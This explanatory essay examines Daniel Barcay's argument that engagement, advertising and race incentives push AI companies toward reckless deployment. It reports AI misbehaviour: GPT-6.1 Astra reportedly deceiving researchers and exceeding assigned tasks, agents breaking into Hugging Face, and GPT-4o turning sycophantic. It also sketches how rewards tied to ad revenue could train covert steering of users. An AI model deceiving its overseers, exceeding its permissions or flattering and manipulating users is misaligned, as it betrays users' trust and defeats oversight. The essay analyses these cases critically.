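# Daniel Barcay on commercial incentives and reckless AI deployment

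## Barcay's argument and the lesson of social media

Daniel Barcay is the executive director of the Center for Humane Technology (CHT), a US nonprofit that studies and campaigns on the effects of consumer technology. According to his official CHT biography, *Daniel Barcay*, he began as a software engineer at Google, where he helped build Google Earth and the location-sharing service Latitude and researched machine learning. He then became chief technology officer of Thiel Macro, an investment firm, where he built predictive models of world markets, and later a vice president of product at Planet Labs, which photographs the Earth by satellite every day. He has led CHT since early 2024 and co-hosts its podcast, *Your Undivided Attention*.

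CHT grew out of a slide deck that Tristan Harris, then at Google, circulated in 2013, urging his colleagues to respect users' attention. He founded the organisation in 2018 with Aza Raskin and Randima Fernando. Its early work dealt with social media, most visibly in the 2020 Netflix documentary *The Social Dilemma*, and it widened its scope once generative AI began to spread. The Center for Humane Technology's *The Issues* describes the organisation's task as finding the incentives behind harmful technology and developing ways to change them. An incentive here is whatever rewards or penalises a company for a choice, such as revenue, market share, investment or legal costs.

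### The argument in four premises

Barcay has made different parts of his case in different places. The numbering and wording of the reconstruction below are not his.

1. Social media showed that rewarding engagement (time spent, clicks, return visits) produces harms that nobody intended.
2. AI companies face similar or stronger rewards.
3. Good intentions do not withstand those rewards.
4. So the rewards must change.

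Barcay gives his fullest account of what went wrong with social media in the Center for Humane Technology's *Echo Chambers of One*, a podcast episode with two MIT researchers, Pattie Maes and Pat Pataranutaporn. He says the platforms set out to hold people's attention to sell advertising, and their algorithms ended up pushing the most outrageous content they could find. With chatbots, he says, "the underlying incentive of user engagement is still there", but companies now compete for users' affection. He thinks this reaches deeper than a feed does because people are in conversation with the product.

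Barcay's clearest text on good intentions is his essay *Advertising is Coming to AI. It's Going to Be a Disaster* (2025), where he writes, "Every major tech platform follows the same arc." Developers first attract users with features that really help them. Then, as growth slows and competition increases, they turn to advertising and selling data. Barcay gave his remedy in an interview for *AI's shift to the intimacy economy* (2025), a newsletter from Project Liberty, which campaigns for people's control over their data. "The market manages risk when harms appear on balance sheets," he said, adding that this is nowhere close to happening with many AI products. According to the newsletter, he estimated that 12 to 18 months were left from October 2025, while business models were still "malleable".

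Social media is only one precedent, though a large one, and the claims about AI companies need their own evidence. But it shows that commercial incentives can cause damage nobody at the company wanted, which is the hardest point to show directly in a young industry.

### "First contact"

The comparison predates Barcay's time at the head of CHT. Harris and Raskin set it out in March 2023 in a talk called "The AI Dilemma", shortly before OpenAI released GPT-4. In the transcript published by The Singju Post, Harris describes social media as humanity's first contact with AI, borrowing the science-fiction term for a first meeting with aliens. When someone scrolls through TikTok, a computation predicts which video will keep that person scrolling. This is a simple kind of AI, and enormous numbers of people encountered it without calling it AI. Raskin calls it "curation AI", which picks what users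 see from what other people have made. The second contact is with "creation AI", which generates the text, images and sound itself.

Harris says "humanity lost" the first encounter. The damage he lists includes addiction, shortened attention spans, polarisation, fake news and the breakdown of democracy. He also says that "no one intended those things to happen" and that engineers were trying to maximise engagement, which seemed innocuous. He readily grants that social media gave people a voice and helped small businesses find customers. But he thinks that talk of the benefits, and later of separate problems, hid the contest for attention behind both. Raskin compares tackling addiction or disinformation one at a time to playing whack-a-mole.

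Harris also argues in the talk that by the time people understood the problem, teenagers' social lives, journalism and elections all depended on the platforms, which made the platforms very hard to regulate. He and Raskin wanted society to act on generative AI before the same thing happened with it.

Barcay also sees a parallel between social media and AI. He told Project Liberty: "With AI, we had this feeling of it was happening again." The newsletter links his remark to the early optimism about social media, which obscured what companies were optimising for. RNZ's *Why now's the time to put up guardrails around AI* (2025), a programme summary from New Zealand's public broadcaster, likewise reports a sense of déjà vu. Harvest Series' *From Social Media to AI* (2025), a podcast episode with Barcay, has a chapter titled "Social media as humanity's first AI contact" (07:16), though that wording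 is the producers'. His view of the damage is close to Harris's. In *Echo Chambers of One*, he says that people are now more polarised, more outraged and more dependent on the platforms.

### How a feed comes to favour outrage

The claim that nobody chose the outcome can sound like an excuse, so it helps to go through the mechanism. A platform has thousands of posts it could show a user and room for a handful. A model trained on past behaviour estimates, for each post, how likely this user is to like it, reply to it, share it or linger on it. The platform multiplies each probability by a weight, according to how much it values that action, and adds up the results:

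score(user, post) = Σ (weight of action × probability that this user takes it)

The posts with the highest scores go to the top. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a like counts 1 and a reply counts 10. A calm post with a 10% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a reply scores 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2. An angry post with a 5% chance of a like and an 8% chance of a reply scores 0.05 + 0.8 = 0.85. The angry post ranks higher, although it is half as likely to be liked.

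The model has learned from past data that people reply to posts that provoke them, including to object, even though the formula has no term for anger. The effect can then reinforce itself, because people who write posts notice which ones spread and write more like them, and the platform retrains its model on the reactions. An engineer who checks the figures sees engagement rising, which is what the company asked for. In a later interview, The Singju Post's *We Have 2 Years Before Everything Changes. We Need To Start Protesting!* (2025), Harris calls such outcomes "success cases" of maximising engagement.

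The problem is that engagement, which is easy to measure, is used as a proxy for whether people are glad of what they saw, which is not. In *Echo Chambers of One*, Barcay says he would like to want to fall asleep over a serious textbook, but he seems to want to scroll YouTube. A system that learns only from behaviour will record the scrolling but not that wish.

### What experiments on feeds found

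Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) measured that gap in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, an audit of Twitter's ranking in early 2023 with about 800 users. They asked each user about the tweets that the engagement algorithm ranked highest and the tweets that a newest-first timeline would have shown. Among political tweets, 62% of the algorithm's picks expressed anger, compared with 52% in the newest-first timeline, and 46% expressed hostility to the other political side, compared with 38%. Readers said the algorithm's political picks made them feel worse about their political opponents. They slightly preferred the algorithm's tweets overall, but did not prefer its political picks.

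This is good evidence for the mechanism, at least on one platform at one time. It also suggests that the problem may not be easy to fix. When the researchers re-ranked tweets by what users said they wanted, angry and hostile content fell, but the new ranking may also have reinforced echo chambers.

An earlier experiment, however, suggests that the extra anger may not have a lasting effect on people. For *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior in an Election Campaign?*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) worked with Meta during the 2020 US election. They moved a random share of consenting Facebook and Instagram users, from samples of more than 20,000 on each platform, to newest-first feeds for three months. These users spent much less time on the platforms, which confirms that the ranking holds attention. They saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy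 sources on both platforms, and less uncivil content on Facebook. Their political attitudes, including their dislike of the other party, did not measurably change.

Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) tested something narrower in *Reranking Partisan Animosity in Algorithmic Social Media Feeds Alters Affective Polarization*. During the 2024 US campaign, they gave 1,256 users of X (formerly Twitter) a browser extension that used a language model to identify posts expressing partisan animosity or anti-democratic attitudes. For ten days, the extension moved these posts up the feed for some users and down for others. Users who saw fewer of them felt about two points warmer toward the other party on a 100-point scale, and users who saw more felt about two points colder.

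The two results are compatible. A newest-first feed changes many things at once, and some of the changes may cancel out, whereas the X experiment changed the amount of one kind of post. Two points is a small shift, though it came within ten days. Neither experiment can show what happens when a platform changes everyone's feed and the people who write the posts adapt, which is the scale of Harris's claims. On this evidence, ranking for engagement does place hostile political content above what people say they want, and such content can make them feel slightly worse about their opponents. The claim that this ranking broke democracy is much larger, and these experiments do not come close to establishing it.

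### The social-media trials

The most prominent recent findings on social media's harm to young people, especially addiction, come from courts. On 25 March 2026, a Los Angeles jury held Meta and Google's YouTube responsible for the depression and anxiety of a young woman who had used social media compulsively since early childhood. The jury awarded her $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages, with Meta to pay 70%, as reported in Michigan Public's *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million* (2026). A day earlier, a New Mexico jury had ordered Meta to pay $375 million in a child safety case, according to Michigan Public's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026).

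The Los Angeles jury split 10–2. The ABA Journal noted that social-media addiction has no agreed definition, and the companies' lawyers tried to raise doubt about whether their technology had caused the plaintiff's troubles. Meta maintains that teenage mental health is "profoundly complex and cannot be linked to a single app". Google said that YouTube is a streaming platform, not a social media site. In June the judge refused to overturn the verdict (*Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*, MediaPost, 2026), and in July Meta appealed (*Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame*, Associated Press, 2026).

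Most of the cases that followed ended in settlements. In August, four states took Meta to trial in Oakland, the first of 29 to try claims under their consumer protection laws. All 29 also alleged that the company illegally collected children's data (Bansal, 2026, *Four States Take Meta to Trial in California*). Meta settled with the states for $17 billion before its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had testified, according to the Associated Press (2026, *Meta reaches $17B settlement with states in landmark trial*). In early November, Snap settled with two teenagers who blamed Snapchat's design for their depression, anxiety and eating disorders (Reuters, 2026, *Snap settles with two teens during trial testing claims social media caused*). Alphabet, Meta and TikTok had already resolved similar allegations (CBS News, 2026, *Snap reaches settlement in social media addiction lawsuit ahead of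 trial*).

A settlement does not prove what caused the harm, and a verdict about one woman's childhood does not show how common such harm is. CHT is also involved, since Raskin testified in the New Mexico case, according to the podcast page for *Can We Still Make Humane Technology?*, an episode of Utopias with Dr. Ramesh Srinivasan. He is best known for inventing infinite scroll, one of the designs Barcay now criticises.

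The Los Angeles verdict complicates the story of harms that nobody intended, because the jurors found that both companies *knew* their designs were dangerous and failed to warn users. Pataranutaporn makes a related objection in *Echo Chambers of One*, arguing that someone is always responsible for a technology and that people should ask who let it get out of control. A company can cause a harm without intending to, learn of it later and carry on because stopping would cost money. If that is what happened, the innocent version of the first premise applies only to the early years. That would strengthen the claim that good intentions give way to rewards, since the claim would no longer depend on the companies' ignorance.

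### Where the comparison holds, and where it strains

The comparison with social media is strongest for training. Developers commonly improve chatbots through reinforcement learning, rewarding the model for outcomes and letting it find its own way to them. Barcay argues in his essay that if advertising revenue becomes a key measure of success, models will develop "strategies for influence that no human engineer explicitly designed". Social media feeds similarly pursued a proxy goal at scale, with methods that nobody wrote down. How close the parallel is, however, depends on what developers actually choose to reward.

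He also describes how models can cause harm without any such reward. He says in the podcast that models that have learned to continue text from the internet play a kind of improv, turning into whatever character the user seems to want. A chatbot could therefore flatter people even if the company behind it had no interest in their screen time. Changing the company's incentives would then help only so far as it gave the developers a reason to find and fix the fault.

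People also use chatbots differently from social media feeds. They open a feed with no particular aim and look at whatever it shows them, but they usually open a chatbot to get something done, and they can tell fairly soon whether a piece of code runs or a letter reads well. Many of them pay for the chatbot and can cancel if it helps them poorly, which ties revenue more closely to usefulness than advertising does. The link is imperfect, because subscriptions also reward a company for making its product hard to give up, and chatbots now carry advertising too.

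For the wider debate about AI, the most important difference between AI and social media is what the systems can do. A commentary from DW, the German broadcaster, agrees with Barcay that incentives shape a technology's largest effects, but points out that AI, unlike a social media feed, answers people, works with them and increasingly acts for them. Harris himself now calls generative AI "a totally different beast". He talks about models that find security holes in software and companies racing to automate their own research. Ranking algorithms offer little guidance on these dangers because they could only reorder posts. Competition may well make the dangers worse, but the history of Facebook does not show how. The Harvest Series episode with Barcay goes beyond social media here, with one chapter on autonomous agents and another on flash crashes, the sudden market collapses in which automated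 trading programs trigger one another.

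## How competition for market share hurries AI releases

Barcay's second premise is that AI companies face rewards at least as strong as those that shaped social media. One of those rewards goes to the company that releases first. *AI in Society*, an unsigned overview from the Center for Humane Technology, calls the rollout of AI "reckless, driven by powerful economic and geopolitical incentives". It says the companies are racing to dominate the market and to be the first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly, AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people.

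CHT does not define "reckless" there, but the word can reasonably be taken to mean releasing a system before its developer understands the risks or has safeguards ready. A company could move fast and still test properly, so speed alone is not reckless. The charge is that competition leads companies to release systems too early.

Barcay's own remarks on the race are brief. In *The Narrow Path*, a Center for Humane Technology podcast episode that he and Raskin recorded with the economist Sam Hammond, he worries that "deploying this recklessly across our society" will cause avoidable chaos. He also rejects the idea that the outcome is inevitable, saying that "whether we're racing to one goal or another is a choice". In February 2026, after the World Economic Forum in Davos, he said in the center's episode *The Race to Build God* that "we can't just run as fast as possible at this". In the same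 episode, Harris, rather than Barcay, explains why companies hurry. He says they need market dominance, users and training data to reach AGI first, and that their investors expect them to get there.

### Three rules about technology

The reasoning behind this goes back to "The AI Dilemma", the 2023 talk in which Harris and Raskin described social media as a first contact with AI. They gave three rules of technology: a new technology creates new responsibilities; if the technology confers power, it starts a race; and if nobody coordinates the race, it ends in tragedy. One of their examples of a new responsibility is the legal right to be forgotten, which nobody needed until computers could keep records of people forever.

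In *The Narrow Path*, Raskin connects the first rule to Hammond's thought experiment in which everyone wakes up with glasses that see through walls and clothing. People could get used to having no privacy, line their homes with shielding, or let the government confiscate the glasses and keep them for itself. Barcay dislikes all three outcomes and says CHT is looking for a path between them.

The third rule is too broad. Companies race each other all the time without coordinating, and customers often get cheaper and better products as a result. A race is more likely to end badly when much of the harm from hurrying falls on outsiders, or when a company that waits alone only falls behind.

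### Two labs deciding when to release

An example with invented numbers, not taken from Barcay, shows how this can happen. Two labs have each finished a new model, and each can test it for longer or release it early. The numbers represent how well each lab does overall, counting everything it cares about, including safety.

| | Lab B tests longer | Lab B releases early |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab A tests longer** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
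| **Lab A releases early** | A gets 4, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

Suppose Lab A expects Lab B to test. Lab A then gets 3 by testing and 4 by releasing early, because it wins customers while Lab B is still testing. If Lab A expects Lab B to release early, it gets 1 by testing and 2 by releasing early. Releasing early is better for Lab A in both cases, and the same is true for Lab B. Both therefore release early and get 2 each, although each would have got 3 if both had tested. A promise to test would not help much by itself, because each lab would still gain by breaking it.

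Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Whether the real race has this structure is disputed. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, an essay on the web forum LessWrong, considers a race to build superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human. Let W be the value of winning, D the size of the loss if the AI escapes control, and p the probability that it does. If both sides pause, each gets 0. A side that builds alone can expect

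(1 − p) × W − p × D

which is negative whenever p is greater than W / (W + D). If disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 10%. Above it, each side would rather pause as long as it is confident that the other will pause too. This is a different game, known as a stag hunt, and what the players mainly need is a way to check on each other. The two-lab example turns into a stag hunt if the 4 falls to 2.5 and the other numbers stay the same.

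*Against racing to AGI* (2025) also disputes that racing is each side's best strategy, partly because racing makes the opponent more likely to race.

These arguments work best for a catastrophe that would also destroy whoever caused it. They work less well for many of the harms that worry Barcay, such as users becoming dependent on a chatbot or institutions being unable to keep up. In those cases the company keeps the revenue while other people suffer most of the harm, so the prisoner's dilemma is probably the better description unless something makes the company pay for the damage.

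### What happens with more competitors

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) presents a fuller model. In it, firms believe that being first to AGI is enormously valuable, and each divides limited resources between speed and safety. Spending on speed raises a firm's chance of arriving first, while spending on safety delays arrival but lowers the risk of "doom", a catastrophe that hits everyone.

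As more firms enter, each puts a larger share of its resources into speed. If the industry's total resources stay fixed, this makes AGI arrive sooner and more likely to end in doom. Beyond a critical number of competitors, firms keep racing even though achieving AGI has negative expected value for them. Dziuda explains in a summary from UChicago Harris (2026), the University of Chicago's public policy school, that a firm still suffers the catastrophe if it drops out and someone else causes it, so it may as well stay in and hope to win.

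In the two-lab example, a lab that holds back to test loses ground, and its rival releases early anyway. But in the Chicago model, where firms choose how much to spend on speed, if one firm can credibly commit to going slower, its rivals should slow down too, and they may all end up better off. Restricting resources such as computing power can also backfire. When there are few firms, giving each of them more resources can lower the risk, because they spend some of the extra on safety.

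The researchers assume that coming first brings a huge prize, so their model cannot show that such a prize exists. The model also covers only a single race to AGI, whereas a company that sells chatbots can lose one round of competition and win the next.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, gives illustrative numbers for a similar race, from the first AI that can automate machine learning engineering to the first that surpasses human scientists in every field. In his example, three competing labs take 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. When a common rule limits how much computing power each lab may use to make AI more capable, they take 69 months and the chance falls to about 4%.

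Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, then set the strength of the competition so that the labs in his model would choose that speed. He works out why they would go so fast. Each lab wants the prize for arriving first, and each bears only part of the danger that its speed creates. These two causes overlap, so the share of the risk he assigns to each depends on which one he removes first. Averaged over both orders, competition for the prize accounts for 65% of the difference in catastrophe risk between racing and the common rule, but less than half (44%) if the starting risk is 25%.

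Gan is less hopeful than the Chicago researchers about one lab slowing down alone. In his model, its rivals slow down only partly, and the industry gets much less safety than it would from a rule that applied to every lab. He applies the same reasoning to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary and covering internal controls, audits and board oversight. Gan points out that it sets no limit on speed, so each lab gains as much from hurrying as before.

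### What the labs did in 2026

Some of the best evidence that AI labs are racing comes from their own staff. In September 2026, days after OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment (getting an AI to pursue the goals its developers intend) and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, said he was leaving because neither his company nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, which reported both statements, found that AI executives and researchers increasingly want governments, rivals and outside institutions to restrain the whole field. The Irish Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had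 joined calls for a slowdown that month.

Companies in a race like the one in the two-lab example should welcome rules that also bind their rivals. But Alex Bores, a New York state legislator, pointed out that OpenAI had worked to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in several states, including Massachusetts. Perhaps the company objected to the details or preferred a national law. Still, an audit requirement that covers every large lab puts none of them at much of a disadvantage, so a dislike of being regulated explains the opposition better than competition does.

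The statements show that insiders believe they are in a dangerous race, but not that a particular product was released before its safeguards were ready. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly supported Coxon but added that he thought the company was "trying its best".

OpenAI's own decisions are the best counterevidence. In August it said it could not rule out that the coming Astra model had "critical" cyber capabilities. It expanded its testing and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). It also stopped training new models for two weeks after its AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In late September, OpenAI cancelled the October release of a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for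 safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). In testing, the model had reportedly tried to deceive researchers and gone beyond its assigned tasks (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*).

OpenAI held back even though it was preparing to sell shares to the public and Anthropic had just insisted that it had no need to slow down itself, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). A simple race model does not predict this. The restraint may have been partly self-interested, since customers have little use for an agent that deceives them. It was also short. The August measures delayed GPT-6 Astra by some weeks, and OpenAI released two more models later in September. A later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #195*.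 The Hugging Face break-in fits CHT's charge fairly well. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI learned of it a week later and only then added monitoring and isolated its test environments more thoroughly.

Anthropic had faced a similar decision in April 2026, when it restricted Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations, to use in securing their software, because the model was so much better at hacking than earlier ones. On 9 June it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the general public. Its announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, described safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. This was not reckless on its face by the definition above, because the company identified a risk, limited access and added protection before the wider release. It is harder to say whether the two months between the releases were long enough.

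These cases rule out the strongest version of the claim, that no company can delay a release under competitive pressure. Competition may still shorten the delay. To test that, researchers would need to compare how long labs spend on safety work when a rival is about to release and when none is.

### Profit, national rivalry and belief

Market share may matter less to the people in charge than competition with China, which US officials talk about far more. In September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent ruled out a pause, arguing that China would not pause either, Axios reported. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that such reasoning could lead officials to accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI rather than fall behind.

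Hammond doubts that the rivalry explains the pursuit of superintelligence. He tells Barcay and Raskin that China is racing to build automated factories, and that market demand is for AI agents that do routine office work, not for something vastly superior to people in every way. He attributes the ambition to the heads of a few companies with "a kind of glint in their eye". Barcay agrees that superintelligence is an ideological goal, and Harris says the belief inside the labs is "like a religion", so neither explains the pursuit solely by profit.

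CHT can reply that it names geopolitical as well as economic incentives, and that these motives reinforce each other. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, says in *The Race to Build God* that many company leaders understand the problem but feel they have no choice. They fear their companies might disappear if they stop competing, and they think they can do more for safety from a leading position, which would give them a principled reason to race as well as a commercial one.

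The right remedy depends on the mix of motives. Legal costs can make a careless release less profitable, but they will do little to deter someone who expects the first AGI to determine the future. A national law also does not bind foreign rivals.

### Faults that would exist without a race

Bengio argues that developers cannot specify perfectly what they want from an AI, so the goals it pursues will always differ somewhat from theirs. Even a nonprofit with no competitors would have this technical problem. Bengio runs a nonprofit, LawZero, which is trying to build an AI that is honest by design, and he says this may take years and a lot of capital.

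In their August 2026 essay *Separating AI's Technological Problems from Its Capitalism Problems*, Schneier and Sanders say that models that mix up facts or fall for simple tricks have technological problems, which the big developers have worked hard on. They consider sycophancy, or telling people what they want to hear, technological too, but blame developers for choosing to train models that please. They treat who benefits from AI and who pays for its energy as questions about capitalist incentives, and think gaps in political and economic systems are the main influence on how companies develop and use AI. As evidence that different incentives produce different technology, they point to the smaller, cheaper models that Chinese developers give away and to Apertus, a publicly funded Swiss model.

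Their view of the cause is therefore close to Barcay's. But unlike critics of the race, they do not want to slow AI's improvement or deployment at all. They would rather tax profits, enforce antitrust law and make companies pay for environmental damage.

GPT-6.1 Astra is an example of how technical and commercial causes can combine. Training could produce a deceptive model without anyone at OpenAI wanting one. Commercial incentives mattered afterwards, when the company had to decide how hard to look for the fault and whether to release the model anyway. Even if competition does not create a technical problem, it can make the problem more dangerous by leaving less time to find it.

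### How fast AI reaches high-stakes work

CHT also says that economic and geopolitical pressure is driving AI rapidly into workplaces, finance, classrooms, governments and militaries. Narayanan and Kapoor expect much slower adoption in their April 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They distinguish inventing AI methods from building products and from adopting them, and argue that institutions and regulation keep adoption in safety-critical fields decades behind what the technology can do. If they are right, a hospital may take years to trust a model with anything important, even if a lab releases it in a hurry.

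Hammond partly agrees, since he expects existing laws on healthcare, finance and education to slow AI down more than any AI law will. But he also says most of the congressional offices he talks to use ChatGPT regularly, in violation of their own guidelines. Staff can adopt a chatbot long before their institution approves it, and members of the public need no approval at all. Agents also broke into Hugging Face before any customer had adopted the unreleased model involved.

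## How engagement and advertising shape what chatbots do

A company that wins users by releasing early still has to keep them. Social media companies kept users by ranking feeds for engagement. Barcay expects AI companies to rely on attachment, a user's emotional bond with the product. He told Project Liberty that companies want their chatbot to feel like "the best confidant and deepest friend". In its newsletter, Project Liberty describes social media as optimising for attention and AI as optimising for attachment. Synapse's *We need a new phrase* (2026), which promotes a talk by Barcay, calls the result the "attachment economy".

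### The race for context

Barcay argues that a chatbot gives better help if it knows a person's goals, personality and habits, so people will choose the one that "just gets you", even if another has better answers. Companies therefore compete to know their users, which he calls the race for context.

Suppose someone asks two chatbots to plan a week of meals. One already has a record that she is diabetic, hates fish and cooks for three. It may well produce the better plan even if the other runs on a stronger model. After a year, she would also have a lot to explain to a new chatbot, which gives her a reason to stay. Moure, O'Reilly and Strauss (2025) argue in *Protocols and Power* that as AI models become interchangeable, tech giants race to lock in users by hoarding their data. Such lock-in doesn't require an emotional bond, so the race for context could be real even if few users form one.

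AI companies extended the race to personal agents in 2026. OpenAI launched its agents, called Dots, in September and opened them to subscribers who pay $20 a month on 2 December, as Fortune reported in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (2026). Dots can browse the web, send email and make purchases without waiting for instructions, through whatever accounts the user connects. Meta's competing agent is called Muse. Mark Zuckerberg said in October that more than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set up Muse accounts in a month and a half, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026). That figure doesn't show how many of them use the agent often or feel attached to it. But an agent connected to an inbox may have years of correspondence to draw on, whereas an ordinary chatbot has mainly what people type into it.

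Barcay worries that the knowledge that makes an assistant helpful would also make it good at manipulation. He compares this to a therapist and a con artist, who both depend on understanding people, and thinks advertising would favour assistants that act like the con artist.

### How a chatbot could learn to sell

The essay opens with a 22-year-old who asks her chatbot how to impress in her first job interview. The chatbot tells her to think first about her clothes. She cannot tell whether this is sound advice or whether the chatbot is steering her towards clothes because fashion retailers bring in more advertising money than career counsellors.

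No one at the company would need to plan this. It would be enough to count revenue in the score that guides reinforcement learning. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the score is

reward = user's rating + w × advertising revenue

where w is the weight the company gives to revenue. An answer that begins with likely interview questions gets a rating of 0.80 and earns nothing. An answer that begins with clothes gets 0.75 and earns 0.10 on average. The clothes answer scores higher whenever w is above 0.5. Training then makes answers like it more common, perhaps also when people ask about first dates or weddings.

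The model has now learned a sales technique that no engineer programmed. The job seeker sees one reasonable answer and has nothing to compare it with. The answer isn't labeled as an ad because no advertiser wrote it. Barcay argues that this makes existing US advertising rules, which rely heavily on disclosure, essentially obsolete. He also expects models to go beyond choosing the topic and use the insecurities and emotional triggers that people have revealed in earlier conversations.

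The harm in this example comes from the incentive and the technology together. If w is zero, the same training method favours the interview questions. If a company wants the revenue but writes its software by hand, somebody has to write the rule that favours clothes, and a regulator or whistleblower can find it.

Barcay says such advertising would be "virtually impossible to detect". That is true for a single user, but it overstates the difficulty for a researcher with access to the model before and after this training. The researcher could ask both versions the same thousand questions and count how often clothes come first in the answers.

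### What user approval did to GPT-4o

OpenAI ran into a version of this problem in April 2025, with a much more innocent reward. An update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, made the model noticeably sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which sometimes favour agreeable responses. The company thinks this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

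OpenAI did not catch the problem before release. Its automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and went ahead because of the users' response. It finished the rollout on Friday 25 April. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time. By Sunday OpenAI knew something was wrong, and on Monday it began restoring the earlier version. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first and shorter account, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

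This is the mechanism Barcay's essay describes, in a real product, with users' approval in place of advertising revenue. OpenAI did not intend to build a chatbot that flattered people, and the update looked like an improvement by the company's own measures. But OpenAI also withdrew the model within days, even though users had seemed to like it, and promised to treat such faults as a reason to block future releases. The flattery was crude enough for people to notice, though milder flattery could have passed every test the company had.

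OpenAI also reported that ChatGPT's memory of a user sometimes worsened the effects of sycophancy, though the company had no evidence that memory increased sycophancy in general. If memory does worsen sycophancy, the race for context about users will make it harder to control.

### Why flattery is good for business

Cheng, Lee and colleagues found that people at least intend to return to a chatbot that flatters them (*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, *Science*, 2026).

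The researchers first measured how often 11 AI models take the user's side. They used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum's readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong in every post, but the models sided with the writer 51% of the time. When the models took a clear position on harmful actions, such as lying or faking a signature, they endorsed them 47% of the time.

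The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the US. In the most realistic one, 800 participants recalled a real conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. According to the study's 2025 preprint, half of them used a version of GPT-4o instructed to treat the user's actions as reasonable and justified, while the other half used a version instructed to treat those actions as unreasonable and unjustified.

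| After talking to the flattering version | Difference from the critical version |
|---|---|
| Belief that they had been in the right | 25% higher |
| Willingness to apologise or repair the relationship | 10% lower |
| Rating of the chatbot's responses | 9% higher |
| Likelihood of using it again for similar questions | 13% higher |

In the other two experiments, participants imagined themselves in a dilemma and read a single reply. The effects on their judgement were larger. Participants who were told that a person wrote the reply trusted it more, but flattery swayed them no more than it swayed those who thought an AI wrote it. When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, about 75% apologised or admitted fault after a critical reply, compared with 50% after a flattering one.

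The study compared a chatbot that approved with one that condemned, so its results do not show that people prefer flattery to tactful, balanced advice, which limits its support for Barcay's argument. The researchers had no neutral version because participants often took neutral replies as approval. They also asked people whether they would return, which is weaker evidence than observing whether they did, and they tested models from 2025 or earlier. Even so, a company that judged these two chatbots by user ratings would have picked the one that left people less willing to apologise.

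### Advertising arrives in ChatGPT

Barcay's essay appeared on 26 November 2025, and events at first went against his argument. On 2 December, OpenAI declared a "code red" and delayed advertising and several other projects to focus on improving ChatGPT's core functions, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI finally pulls trigger on ChatGPT ads after monthslong delay*. The delay lasted about six weeks, until OpenAI announced on 16 January 2026, in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026), that it would soon begin testing ads.

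Ads in ChatGPT started in the US on 9 February, for adults on the free plan and the $8-a-month Go plan. The more expensive plans have no ads. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) announced that ad revenue had reached an annual rate of $1 billion by the end of August, which is still less than a dollar a year for each weekly user. In October, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* gave totals of more than 100,000 advertisers so far and 89 countries. The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries* gave 83 countries, and reported that there had been 20,000 advertisers in late August.

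Barcay was right that advertising was coming soon. He feared ads hidden in the conversation, but the ones OpenAI introduced were labelled and appeared below the answers. In October it added a visual format that can appear while ChatGPT generates an image. OpenAI promises that ads do not influence answers and that it does not optimise for time spent in ChatGPT. When it began testing ads, it also kept them away from users under 18 and from topics such as health and politics.

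The system that picks ChatGPT's ads runs separately from the one that writes its replies, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026). The ad system turns the conversation into search queries and numerical representations to find matching ads, and a language model reads the chat and suggests candidates. The ad system also runs auctions, according to Osmundson's *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (2026).

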